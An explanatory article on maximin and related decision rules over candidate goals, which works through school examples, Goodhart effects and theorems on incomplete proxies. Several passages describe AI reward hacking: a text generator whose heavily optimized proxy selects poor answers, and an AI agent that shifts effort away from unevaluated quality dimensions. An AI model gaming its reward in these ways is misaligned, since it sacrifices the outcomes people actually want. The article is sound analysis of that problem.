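# Worst-case optimization over candidate goals when the true goal is not among them

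## Goals, proxies and sets of candidate goals

Worst-case optimization over candidate goals is a method for choosing an action when the decision maker is unsure which objective is right. The decision maker lists several objectives that might be right, scores every available action on each, and takes the action whose lowest score is highest. Statisticians and economists have studied rules of this kind since the 1940s. They matter in artificial intelligence because nobody knows how to fully specify what a machine should achieve, and a machine that pursues a slightly wrong objective very competently may do badly on the right one. The method guarantees a minimum score on the right objective, provided that objective is on the list.

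Parents want their children to learn things that last, but the authority that runs the school judges it by test scores. In this example, lasting learning is the *true goal*, written U\*, which is the objective by which people finally judge the outcome. (Whether any such single objective exists is disputed.) The test score is a *proxy*, an objective that someone optimizes in place of the true goal. Each is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To optimize is to search the available actions for the one whose outcome has the highest number.

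When an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program makes a series of decisions, a *policy* assigns an action to each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Test scores give parents some information about learning, but they may give less once a school's future depends on them. In Texas, pass rates on the tenth-grade exam, which also served as a school-leaving exam, rose from 57 to 78 percent between 1994 and 2000, according to Education Next (2022). The research it summarizes gives reason to doubt such gains, because scores often rise dramatically on tests with consequences but only slightly or not at all on tests of similar content without them.

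More recent figures are less dramatic. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal sample test with low stakes for any one school. Between 2009 and 2024, state scores rose relative to NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, but the two sets of trends still had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.83. So the proxy had drifted but remained informative. Teaching to the test and cheating could produce such a gap, but so could a difference in what the two tests cover. NAEP is also a proxy, and nobody has a direct measurement of U\* to check either test against.

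### Why harder optimization parts the two

*Reward hacking* commonly refers to an artificial agent raising its proxy reward at the expense of the true goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a small example in which a text generator can produce a good, fair or poor answer to a question, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. By default, it gives the good and fair answers 49 percent of the time each, and the poor one 2 percent of the time. The proxy mixes true value with an irrelevant feature that the poor answer has a lot of, so the good answer scores 0.62, the fair one 0.48 and the poor one 0.64.

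This proxy has a correlation of about 0.88 with true value over the generator's ordinary output, but the worst answer has the highest proxy score. To see the effect of optimization effort, suppose an optimizer draws several answers at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A short calculation gives the averages.

| Answers drawn | Average proxy score of the answer kept | Average true value of the answer kept |
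|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Light optimization helps because it mostly replaces fair answers with good ones, but heavy optimization does harm because a hundred draws will probably include the rare poor answer that the proxy scores highest. In the school example, that answer corresponds to a booklet of leaked exam questions. Such booklets are too rare among ordinary teaching materials to disturb the correlation between scores and learning, but an intensive search for higher scores tends to find them.

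Some imperfect proxies remain useful under heavy optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error and compares how often each takes extreme values. When extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high proxy score still suggests a good outcome, and further optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

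The risk of optimizing a proxy also depends on how capable the optimizer is. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless its designers have put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. Under a fairly mild condition, a much cruder proxy can still improve on present performance if the designers constrain the agent tightly enough. These results are theorems about a model, and they do not establish how tightly a particular agent must be constrained to be safe.

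### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policy makers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term *Goodhart effect* for the breakdown, under optimization, of the relation between a proxy and the true goal. It distinguishes four kinds, which the school example can illustrate.

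In the *regressional* kind, the proxy contains noise, so choosing the school with the highest scores partly selects for a lucky year. In the *extremal* kind, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when practice papers, useful for an hour a week, fill the whole timetable. In the *causal* kind, the decision maker's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher raises the marks in the register but the pupils learn nothing more. In the *adversarial* kind, someone with other aims exploits the proxy, as when a head teacher arranges for the weakest pupils to be absent on test day.

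The regressional kind is the mildest, and simple arithmetic describes it. Suppose that a school's score is its quality plus luck, that the two are independent, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. A school 20 points above the average is then, on average, only 10 points better than the average school. Choosing it is still sensible, but anyone who expected the full 20 points will suffer *predictable disappointment*: an average shortfall of the chosen option's true value below its estimate that one could have foreseen. (A Bayesian estimate with a correct prior would remove that shortfall.)

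The other kinds are harder to anticipate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that the four kinds tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization power increases. If that is roughly right, good results under weak optimization are poor evidence about results under strong optimization.

### Three ways of choosing with a list of goals

The school could use several proxies instead of one, such as exam results, attendance and what pupils still remember two years later. Adding proxies does little by itself, and Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that several metrics together show much the same dynamics as one. Whether the extra proxies help depends largely on how the decision maker combines them.

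A *candidate set* is the set of objectives that a method treats as possibly true; some papers call it an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set. For example, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) replaces an artificial agent's single reward function with the set of reward functions that are feasible given what the designers currently know. Below, U₁, U₂ and so on are the candidates, and U₁(a) is the score of action a under U₁.

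The most familiar rule is to give each candidate goal a weight, usually the probability that it is the true goal, and choose the action with the highest weighted average score. A weighted average of candidates, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is called a *mixture*, so this rule optimizes one particular mixture. It applies expected utility theory, in which the decision maker should prefer the option with the greatest expected value under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as the orthodox view.

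*Maximin* does without weights. The lowest score that any candidate gives an action is that action's *floor*, and maximin chooses the action with the highest floor:

choose a to maximize minᵢ Uᵢ(a).

*Minimax regret* also does without weights, but it measures each action against what was achievable. The regret of an action under a candidate is the gap between its score and the best score that any available action gets under that same candidate. The rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

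choose a to minimize maxᵢ [ max_b Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a) ].

The same definition applies to policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) computes a policy's regret in each of a finite list of models, which may differ in their reward functions, and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the rules to two statisticians. Abraham Wald studied both the average and the worst case in the 1940s, in terms of losses to keep small instead of scores to keep high, and Leonard Savage put forward minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book. (Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it, as *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* points out.)

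The rules can lead to different choices even in a small problem. Suppose a head teacher can pay for either an intensive exam course or a reading programme, and does not know whether parents will eventually judge the school by exam skills or by lasting understanding.

| | Score if the goal is exam skills | Score if the goal is lasting understanding | Average, equal weights | Floor | Largest regret |
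|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam course | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reading programme | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

The average and minimax regret both favour the exam course, which scores much higher than the reading programme under one candidate and only slightly lower under the other. Maximin favours the reading programme because it compares only the lowest scores, and 4 is more than 3. Different weights can change which rules agree. If exam skills are given a probability of only one in ten, the averages become 3.7 for the exam course and 4.1 for the reading programme, so the average and maximin both favour the reading programme, while minimax regret still favours the exam course.

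All three rules also need the candidate goals to be scored on a common scale. Multiplying every score in the column for lasting understanding by ten leaves the reading programme better than the exam course under that goal, but it reverses all three recommendations. Somebody has to decide how much of one goal is worth how much of another, because the goals themselves don't determine this.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that is not chosen can also change which of the other options is recommended. With the original scores, adding a museum project that scores 0 for exam skills and 9 for lasting understanding raises the exam course's largest regret to 6, while the reading programme's stays at 5. The recommendation therefore switches from the exam course to the reading programme. Maximin avoids this problem, but a single candidate goal with harsh scores can set the minimum score of every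 action and so determine the whole decision.

### Where the list comes from, and what it can leave out

The weights in the average normally come from Bayesian reasoning. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the decision maker gives the hypotheses before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is the set of probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e),

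where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. Say the head teacher starts with even odds on the two goals, and parents then turn down an offer of free exam coaching. If a refusal is three times as probable from parents who care about lasting understanding, the posterior is three quarters for lasting understanding and one quarter for exam skills. The average still favours the exam course, though only until the probability of exam skills drops below one in six.

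The formula also rules out any goal that nobody thought of. Such a goal has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever the evidence. If parents will in fact judge the school by whether their children grew up kind, but the list contains only exam skills and lasting understanding, then refused coaching offers can only shift probability between those two goals, however many offers there are.

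*Realizability* is the assumption that at least one hypothesis under consideration is true. In a Bayesian setting, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, the prior must give the true environment some probability. For maximin, the corresponding assumption is that U\* belongs to the candidate set. If it does, the chosen action can't do worse than its floor. Guarantees for the average usually also require the weights to be right.

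*Misspecification* means that a model's assumptions are wrong, including when no hypothesis under consideration is true. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" more narrowly, for any case in which a proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Every goal in a candidate set may be a proxy that is misspecified in this narrower sense.

One symptom of misspecification is a loss of *calibration*, the agreement between stated estimates or probabilities and the average outcome when they are given. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she announced a 70 percent chance. A decision maker who doubts the whole list of candidate goals may use a *reference policy*, a known and trusted way of acting such as last year's timetable, and either compare new policies with it or keep them close to it.

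A longer list of candidate goals weakens the assumption that the true goal is on it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates a principle from Charles Manski, an economist who works on decisions under weak assumptions. This principle, the Law of Decreasing Credibility, holds that an inference is less credible the stronger its assumptions are. A short list of goals is a strong assumption, but a list can also be too long. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every candidate and better under some. According to Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, a list that is too short makes some actions look dominated when they are not, and a list that is too long leaves in some actions that the decision maker could have dismissed. They concede that advice to use a "realistic" list is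 still vague, because it doesn't specify what counts as realistic.

They also add a residual possibility, "none of the above", to those the decision maker can name. The decision maker does not know its consequences. Classical decision theory treats this possibility as impossible, so its averages, floors and regrets cover only the named ones. In the head teacher's table, it would be a third column with both scores blank. The missing scores could be far below 3, and they could reverse the order of the two actions. This raises the question of what each rule guarantees if the true goal was never on the list.

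## What maximin guarantees, and the condition it needs

Maximin's guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true goal U\* is one of the candidates, its score for an action a is one of the numbers over which the minimum runs, and so

U\*(a) ≥ minᵢ Uᵢ(a) = floor(a).

This holds for every action, however it was chosen. Maximin picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. The proof uses no probabilities and doesn't depend on how hard the optimizer searches. Examining more actions can raise the guaranteed value but never lower it, and the true value stays at or above it. Heavy optimization of a single proxy gives no such guarantee, as the text generator's poor answers showed.

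Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, began with the corresponding assumption about facts instead of goals. An inspector, for example, must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what share of them is defective. Wald assumed that the unknown probability distribution belongs to a given class, and he treated this class as part of the statement of the problem. He added that in most problems it is smaller than the class of all possible distributions. His theory therefore leaves open whether the class contains the true distribution.

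The guarantee also covers every mixture of the candidates. If U\* = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, where the w's are the mixture's weights, then U\*(a) is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least floor(a), so it is at least floor(a) too. The head teacher does not have to find out how much parents care about exam skills relative to lasting understanding, because the guarantee holds for any proportion.

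Work on reward learning often relies on an assumption of this kind. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire studied a program that learns by watching an expert whose reward function it does not know. Following earlier work, they assumed that the true reward is a linear combination of known features that the program can observe, which excludes any reward that depends on other features. With this assumption and enough examples, their algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the expert's.

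### A missing goal

Suppose the head teacher has three options: exam drill (A), a mixed timetable (B) and a twelve-hour school day (C). U₁ measures exam skills, U₂ measures lasting understanding, and U₃ is the average of U₁ and U₂. U₄ is an overall judgement that also counts the pupils' health.

| | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | Floor over U₁ and U₂ | Floor with U₄ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
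| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | −20 | 7 | −20 |

With only U₁ and U₂ on the list, maximin picks C, whose floor is 7. C is worth 7 if parents judge by U₁, U₂ or any mixture of them, but −20 if they judge by U₄, which is 27 below that floor. Once the head teacher adds U₄ to the list, maximin picks B, which has a floor of 4 and is worth at least 4 under every goal in the table.

The equally weighted average and minimax regret fail in the same way. Both choose C when the list contains only U₁ and U₂, and both switch to B when U₄ is added. The error here comes from the list, so combining its members differently would not have helped.

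The guarantee needs less than membership, however. Write â for the action chosen. It is enough that

floor(â) ≤ U\*(â).

A goal that scores A at −50, B at 3 and C at 9 is not a mixture of U₁ and U₂, since every mixture of them scores C at exactly 7. Its score for A is also far from theirs. But it scores C above 7, so the guarantee from maximin over U₁ and U₂ still holds. The guarantee holds whenever the true goal is one of the candidates or a mixture of them, but it can also hold when the true goal is neither.

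This weaker condition only restates the guarantee as an assumption, but it is useful because it shows which actions a decision maker needs evidence about. Once they have computed the maximin action, they can investigate that action alone, perhaps by running the twelve-hour day for a week with volunteers. If they want the guarantee before they know what the optimizer will choose, the condition must hold at every action it might choose.

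If U₄ is the true goal, the condition holds at A, fails by 1 at B and fails by 27 at C. Maximin chose C, the action whose floor overstated its true value the most. This won't always happen, but errors that raise an action's floor make maximin more likely to choose it.

### Candidates that are nearly right

A list may contain no exact description of the true goal but come close to it. Suppose some mixture of the candidates differs from U\* by at most ε at every available action. Then

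U\*(a) ≥ mixture(a) − ε ≥ floor(a) − ε,

so the guarantee weakens by ε and no more. Only errors in one direction matter. U\* may exceed the mixture by any amount without harming the guarantee.

For an agent that makes a series of decisions, ε must bound the error in a policy's total value, which can be much larger than the error in the reward at any one step. If the error per step is at most δ, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ < 1, the errors can add up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step can lower the total by 10.

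An estimate of ε from past data can be too low, because the data cover only the options already tried. Suppose the school has tried only A and B, and the true goal is U₄. A mixture with a weight of 1/11 on U₁ and 10/11 on U₂ scores A at about 0.9 and B at about 5.1. The true scores are 2 and 4, so the mixture is within 1.1 of the truth on both. The head teacher might conclude that C is worth at least 7 − 1.1 = 5.9, but its true score is −20.

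More data on A and B would not reveal the mistake, because a good fit on those two actions does not limit the error at C. Even with data on C, the head teacher could still miss the mistake by checking only the average error, which a rare case like the leaked exam booklets barely affects. To establish ε, the decision maker needs either evidence about all the available actions or a reason to believe that the untried ones resemble those already tried.

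### Maximin as optimization of one proxy

The minimax theorem, a result from the theory of two-player games, shows that using a list of goals does little to free the decision maker from relying on a single objective.

Suppose that the list is finite and that policies may be randomized, meaning that the decision maker may leave the choice of action to chance with whatever probabilities she likes. The score of a randomized policy π is its average score. The theorem then gives

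max over π of minᵢ Uᵢ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(π).

On the left, the decision maker picks a policy and then faces the goal on which that policy does worst. On the right, an imaginary opponent first picks a mixture of the goals, with weights w, and the decision maker responds with the best policy for that mixture. Both sides have the same value, v.

Let w\* be the opponent's best choice of weights, and let π\* be a maximin policy. From the right-hand side, no policy scores more than v under the mixture with weights w\*. From the left-hand side, π\* scores at least v under every candidate, and therefore under every mixture of them. So π\* scores exactly v under the w\* mixture, which means it maximizes that weighted average of the goals.

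Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the equality for Markov decision processes, the standard model of a series of decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The proof works because a policy's value is linear in the reward function. The value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later occasions counting for less. For a finite list of reward functions, linear programming can find a maximin policy by finding the largest number t for which some policy has a value of at least t under every candidate.

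In the school's case, C is the best action under every mixture of U₁ and U₂ that puts a weight of at most 0.7 on U₁. A head teacher who applied maximin to the two goals would therefore choose the same action as one who ignored exam skills and optimized U₂ alone. When U₄ is added to the list, the only set of weights that fits the theorem puts all the weight on U₄, so maximin over the three goals amounts to optimizing U₄.

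Wald called such weights a "least favorable" prior because they make the best achievable result as bad as possible. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax decision rule is also the Bayesian choice for someone who holds that prior. He compared the problem to a game against Nature, but conceded that Nature can hardly want to maximize the statistician's losses. The weights come from the list of goals and the available actions, not from anyone's estimate of which goal is right, so adding an action can change them.

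The w\* mixture is therefore a proxy, and a maximin policy maximizes it even if it misrepresents the true goal. This carries the same risks as optimizing any other single proxy. The maximin policy has a known floor across the list, which an arbitrary proxy's maximizer may lack, but that floor holds for U\* only under the conditions above. Minimax regret has the same problem. A policy's regret on each goal is a fixed number for that goal minus the policy's score, so with randomized policies and a finite list, a minimax-regret policy also maximizes some mixture.

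The theorem also shows when the floor condition holds whichever policy the optimizer chooses. With a finite set of actions, the floor is at or below U\* for every randomized policy exactly when some mixture of the candidates never rates an action above its value under U\*.

The equivalence requires randomization. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and two candidate reward functions, in which each candidate assigns 1 to a different action and 0 to the other. Either action alone has a floor of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin at each step has a floor of ½ per step. If we add a third action that scores 0.4 under both candidates, maximin without the coin selects it, even though no mixture of the candidates ranks it first, because one of the other two actions always scores at least ½. With the coin, maximin selects the toss, and the equivalence holds again. The floor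 of ½ is only an average over tosses, and a single toss may well yield 0.

Randomizing can raise the floor considerably. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) reports a test on ten small problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn reward functions. Choosing the single action with the highest floor achieved 0.56 of the best floor randomization could reach. Picking among the five actions with equal probability did slightly better, at 0.60.

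A maximin policy maximizes the w\* mixture, but a policy that maximizes the mixture need not be maximin. In the coin example, the mixture weights the two goals equally, so both actions score ½ and every policy is optimal, including one that always takes the first action and has a floor of 0. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about regret. The best policy for the worst-case prior attains the right value under that prior, but it may not be a minimax policy. If the best policy for the mixture is unique, it must be the maximin policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which concerns training AI systems on human preferences, uses uniqueness and some further assumptions to show that the best policy for one worst-case reward also solves the maximin problem.

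All of this assumes that the agent cannot see its true reward while it acts. As Grand-Clément points out, an agent that sees its reward in the coin example can discover which candidate is true in one step, then collect 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, this raises the floor over the two candidates from 5 to 9.5. But the new floor doesn't extend to mixtures. Under the equal mixture, both actions give a reward of ½, so the agent collects only 5. The averaging argument fails because the policy's actions now depend on the reward, so its value is no longer linear in the reward.

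### Low floors and different scales

Even when U\* is on the list, the guaranteed score may be poor. Adding a candidate can never raise an action's floor and will often lower it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* calls a policy's worst-case value its "security level" and notes that maximizing it generally leads to conservative policies. If the list contains both a goal and its negative, every action has a floor of zero or less, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that no policy can do well in the worst case on such a list. The action with the highest floor also may not be the best one under the true goal. If U₁ is the true goal, for example, C is worth 7 but A would have been worth 10.

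Some people may choose cautiously even without a guarantee. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 percent likely in the second urn. A set of probabilities can explain it if people judge each bet by its worst case. For example, someone who thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 30 to 70 percent would treat any bet on the second urn as having a 30 percent chance of winning, against 50 percent for the first.

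Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three are standard consistency and continuity requirements. The fourth is that mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportions, does not reverse the person's preference between them. The fifth is a taste for hedging, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. The person then acts as if she had one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set.

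This theorem supports maximin as a coherent way to choose, but it does not establish the guarantee, because the set describes the person's preferences and the true probabilities may lie outside it. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention interpreting the set as the possible distributions in a statistical problem, as in Wald's theory. That interpretation again requires the assumption that the true distribution is in the set.

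The theorem also uses a single utility function for all the probability distributions, so the expected utilities are on a common scale. The same approach could be applied to goals by treating "which goal is right" as the unknown fact, but the scores of different goals do not come with a common scale. Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The actions a goal favours therefore do not determine its scale or zero point.

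Maximin depends on both the scale and the zero point of each goal's scores. The exam course and the reading programme illustrated the effect of scale. The zero point matters if, for example, the head teacher adds 30 to all of U₄'s scores, making them 32 for A, 34 for B and 10 for C. U₄ still ranks the options as before, but the floors over U₁, U₂ and the shifted U₄ are now 0 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, so maximin chooses C again. If the shifted U₄ is the true goal, the guarantee holds because C scores 10, above its floor of 7, but C is still by far the worst option for the pupils. Adding constants to a goal's scores does not change which option the equally weighted average or minimax regret recommends.

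## When every candidate leaves out the same thing

Adding U₄ fixed the head teacher's list only because somebody could score each timetable for its effect on the pupils' health. If the school measures nothing about health, every goal the head teacher writes down will leave it out, however long the list is.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a single proxy with this kind of gap. In the case they studied, a designer cares about many things, can tell an AI system about only some of them, and then lets the system optimize.

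In their model, a state of the world is a list of n numerical features, such as the well-being of one person or the diversity of what people read. The true goal U\* rises whenever any feature rises. The proxy depends on only k < n of the features and rises with each of those. The remaining features are *unmentioned*. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. All these functions are continuous. The optimizer moves the world through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

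### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose a state maximizes the proxy while some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the feature.
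2. The cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every feature. The state is now below the cost limit.
3. Raise one of the mentioned features by an amount small enough to keep the cost within the limit. Continuity guarantees that such an amount exists.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was, so the original state did not maximize it after all.

This happens even if the proxy doesn't penalize the unmentioned features, because they use up resources that could raise the proxy.

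The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the true goal is x + y. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is x alone. The optimizer ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25.

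The model does not specify the route the optimizer takes. On one possible route from (3, 3), the optimizer first uses up the spare resources and then starts to give up beauty to gain happiness.

| State (x, y) | Proxy: x | True goal: x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The true goal's value rises at first and then falls below where it started. In the last step, giving up one unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the optimizer still does it because beauty has no effect on the proxy.

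Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a content recommendation service. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four features can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. True utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell below its starting value whichever two features the proxy included. If no feature can be negative, the optimizer ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. An even division would give 5 of each, for a total of 20.

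### When the neglect does harm

Driving a feature to its minimum is sometimes the right choice. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. With lower bounds of 0, the optimizer ends at (0, 5), which is also the best state under the true goal, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and adds twice as much value. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption to imply anything about harm.

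Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that, for any level of true utility, the states that satisfy the cost limit and reach that level form a *compact* set. Such a set contains its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Neth calls this assumption Compactness. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that exceeds the cost limit or falls below the chosen level of utility. The assumption does not involve the lower bounds.

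They prove in their second theorem that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of true utility, optimizing the proxy eventually takes true utility to that level or below if an unmentioned feature's lower bound is low enough. This happens because raising some features indefinitely requires lowering others indefinitely, and under Compactness that exchange must eventually reduce true utility.

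The first of Neth's two objections is that the theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, but if the world starts at (2, 2), the true goal rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty reaches zero before the optimizer would otherwise stop reducing it.

His second objection is that Compactness excludes every true goal that has a worst possible value. If the chosen level is below that value, every state reaches it, including states arbitrarily far away. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes the totals between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Moving from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still makes things worse, but Compactness no longer holds, so the condition doesn't cover this case of harm.

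Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, is the condition that in every feasible state that maximizes the true goal, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Since the optimizer drives all the unmentioned features to their minimum, it can't end in any of those best states. This proves that the outcome is worse than the best feasible state, but not that it is worse than the starting point. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, yet optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) is still better than doing nothing.

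*Actual Balance* also depends on the starting state. It requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and that its fall to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other features. If the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was at the start. It holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

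Neth also measures the two kinds of loss. The *ideal proxy loss* is the true goal's highest possible value minus its value where the proxy is highest, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This is also the most it is worth giving up to learn the true goal and optimize that instead. The *actual proxy loss* is the true goal's value at the starting state minus its value at the final state. It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), so the second case is a small gain.

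Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that a feature will end at its minimum, and the condition adds that any such state is worse than the present one, so the harm follows immediately. It still improves on Compactness, because people can judge it without knowing the true goal in full. The head teacher would have to ask whether any gain in exam skills and understanding could make up for the worst health that pupils might have. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a judgment of which states are best, so someone who doubts that value comes in precise amounts can accept either condition.

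### From one proxy to a candidate set

An obvious response is to use several proxies and insist on doing well by all of them. Neth mentions this technique and cites *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to training language models. The proxies there are *reward models*, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to Coste and colleagues, optimizing one such model usually improves performance for a while, but then often makes it worse. Neth briefly comments that a whole set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure.

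The first theorem makes this comment precise. Suppose a list contains finitely many candidates, each of which rises with every one of the same k features and ignores the rest. If one of the k features rises, every candidate's score rises, so the lowest score rises too. The lowest score is therefore itself a function that rises with those k features and ignores the others. This makes it another incomplete proxy, and maximizing it drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum.

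Averaging the candidates does not help, and neither does minimax regret. As with worst-case optimization, neither rule gives any weight to what every candidate leaves out. A weighted average of functions that rise with the k features also rises with them. Under minimax regret, when every candidate's score rises, each gets closer to its own best score, so the largest shortfall shrinks.

The candidates don't have to depend on the same features, as long as there is a feature they all leave out. If one candidate is x and another is y, raising x alone may leave the lower of the two unchanged, so the third step of the proof needs a small change. The optimizer uses the freed resources to raise all the mentioned features slightly, rather than just one. This raises every candidate, and therefore the minimum across them.

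Suppose three features x, y and z are nonnegative and sum to 12. The candidate goals are x and y, and the true goal is min(x, y, z). At (4, 4, 4), both candidates equal 4, and the true goal is also 4, its highest possible value. The maximin solution is (6, 6, 0), which maximizes the lower of x and y. This raises both candidates to 6 but reduces the true goal to 0.

The value therefore rises under every goal on the list but falls to 0 under the true goal. The floor is 6, so the floor condition fails by 6.

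Had the world started with plenty of z, the early results would have looked excellent.

| State (x, y, z) | Floor over x and y | True goal: min(x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3, 6) | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 6 | 0 |

Up to (4, 4, 4), the floor equals the true goal. A designer who tested the list only in that range would find no error and could reasonably conclude that the list was complete. Beyond that point, each one-unit increase in the floor lowers the true goal by two units.

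Adding z as a third candidate solves the problem. The minimum of x, y and z reaches its highest value, 4, only at (4, 4, 4), so maximin chooses that state again. The true goal is still neither on the list nor a mixture of the three candidates. It is 0 at (12, 0, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 0, 12), while any mixture scores above 0 in at least one of these states. The guarantee still holds because the true goal happens to be the minimum of x, y and z.

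The average does not recover in the same way. Since x, y and z always add up to 12, their equally weighted average is 4 in every state, so it does not favor (4, 4, 4) over (12, 0, 0). Once the list covers all the features, how the decision maker combines the candidates matters again.

### Partial neglect, and features with the wrong weights

An optimizer may care somewhat about the true goal as well as its evaluation. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) allows for this in a model adapted from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and its evaluators together cover only some of them. The evaluation drives the agent's behaviour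 to a degree λ, between 0 and 1, and the true goal drives the rest. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than would be optimal under the true goal, and that it puts in strictly less whenever every dimension receives some effort. This holds for any combination of human raters, reward models and fixed rules that leaves a dimension unevaluated.

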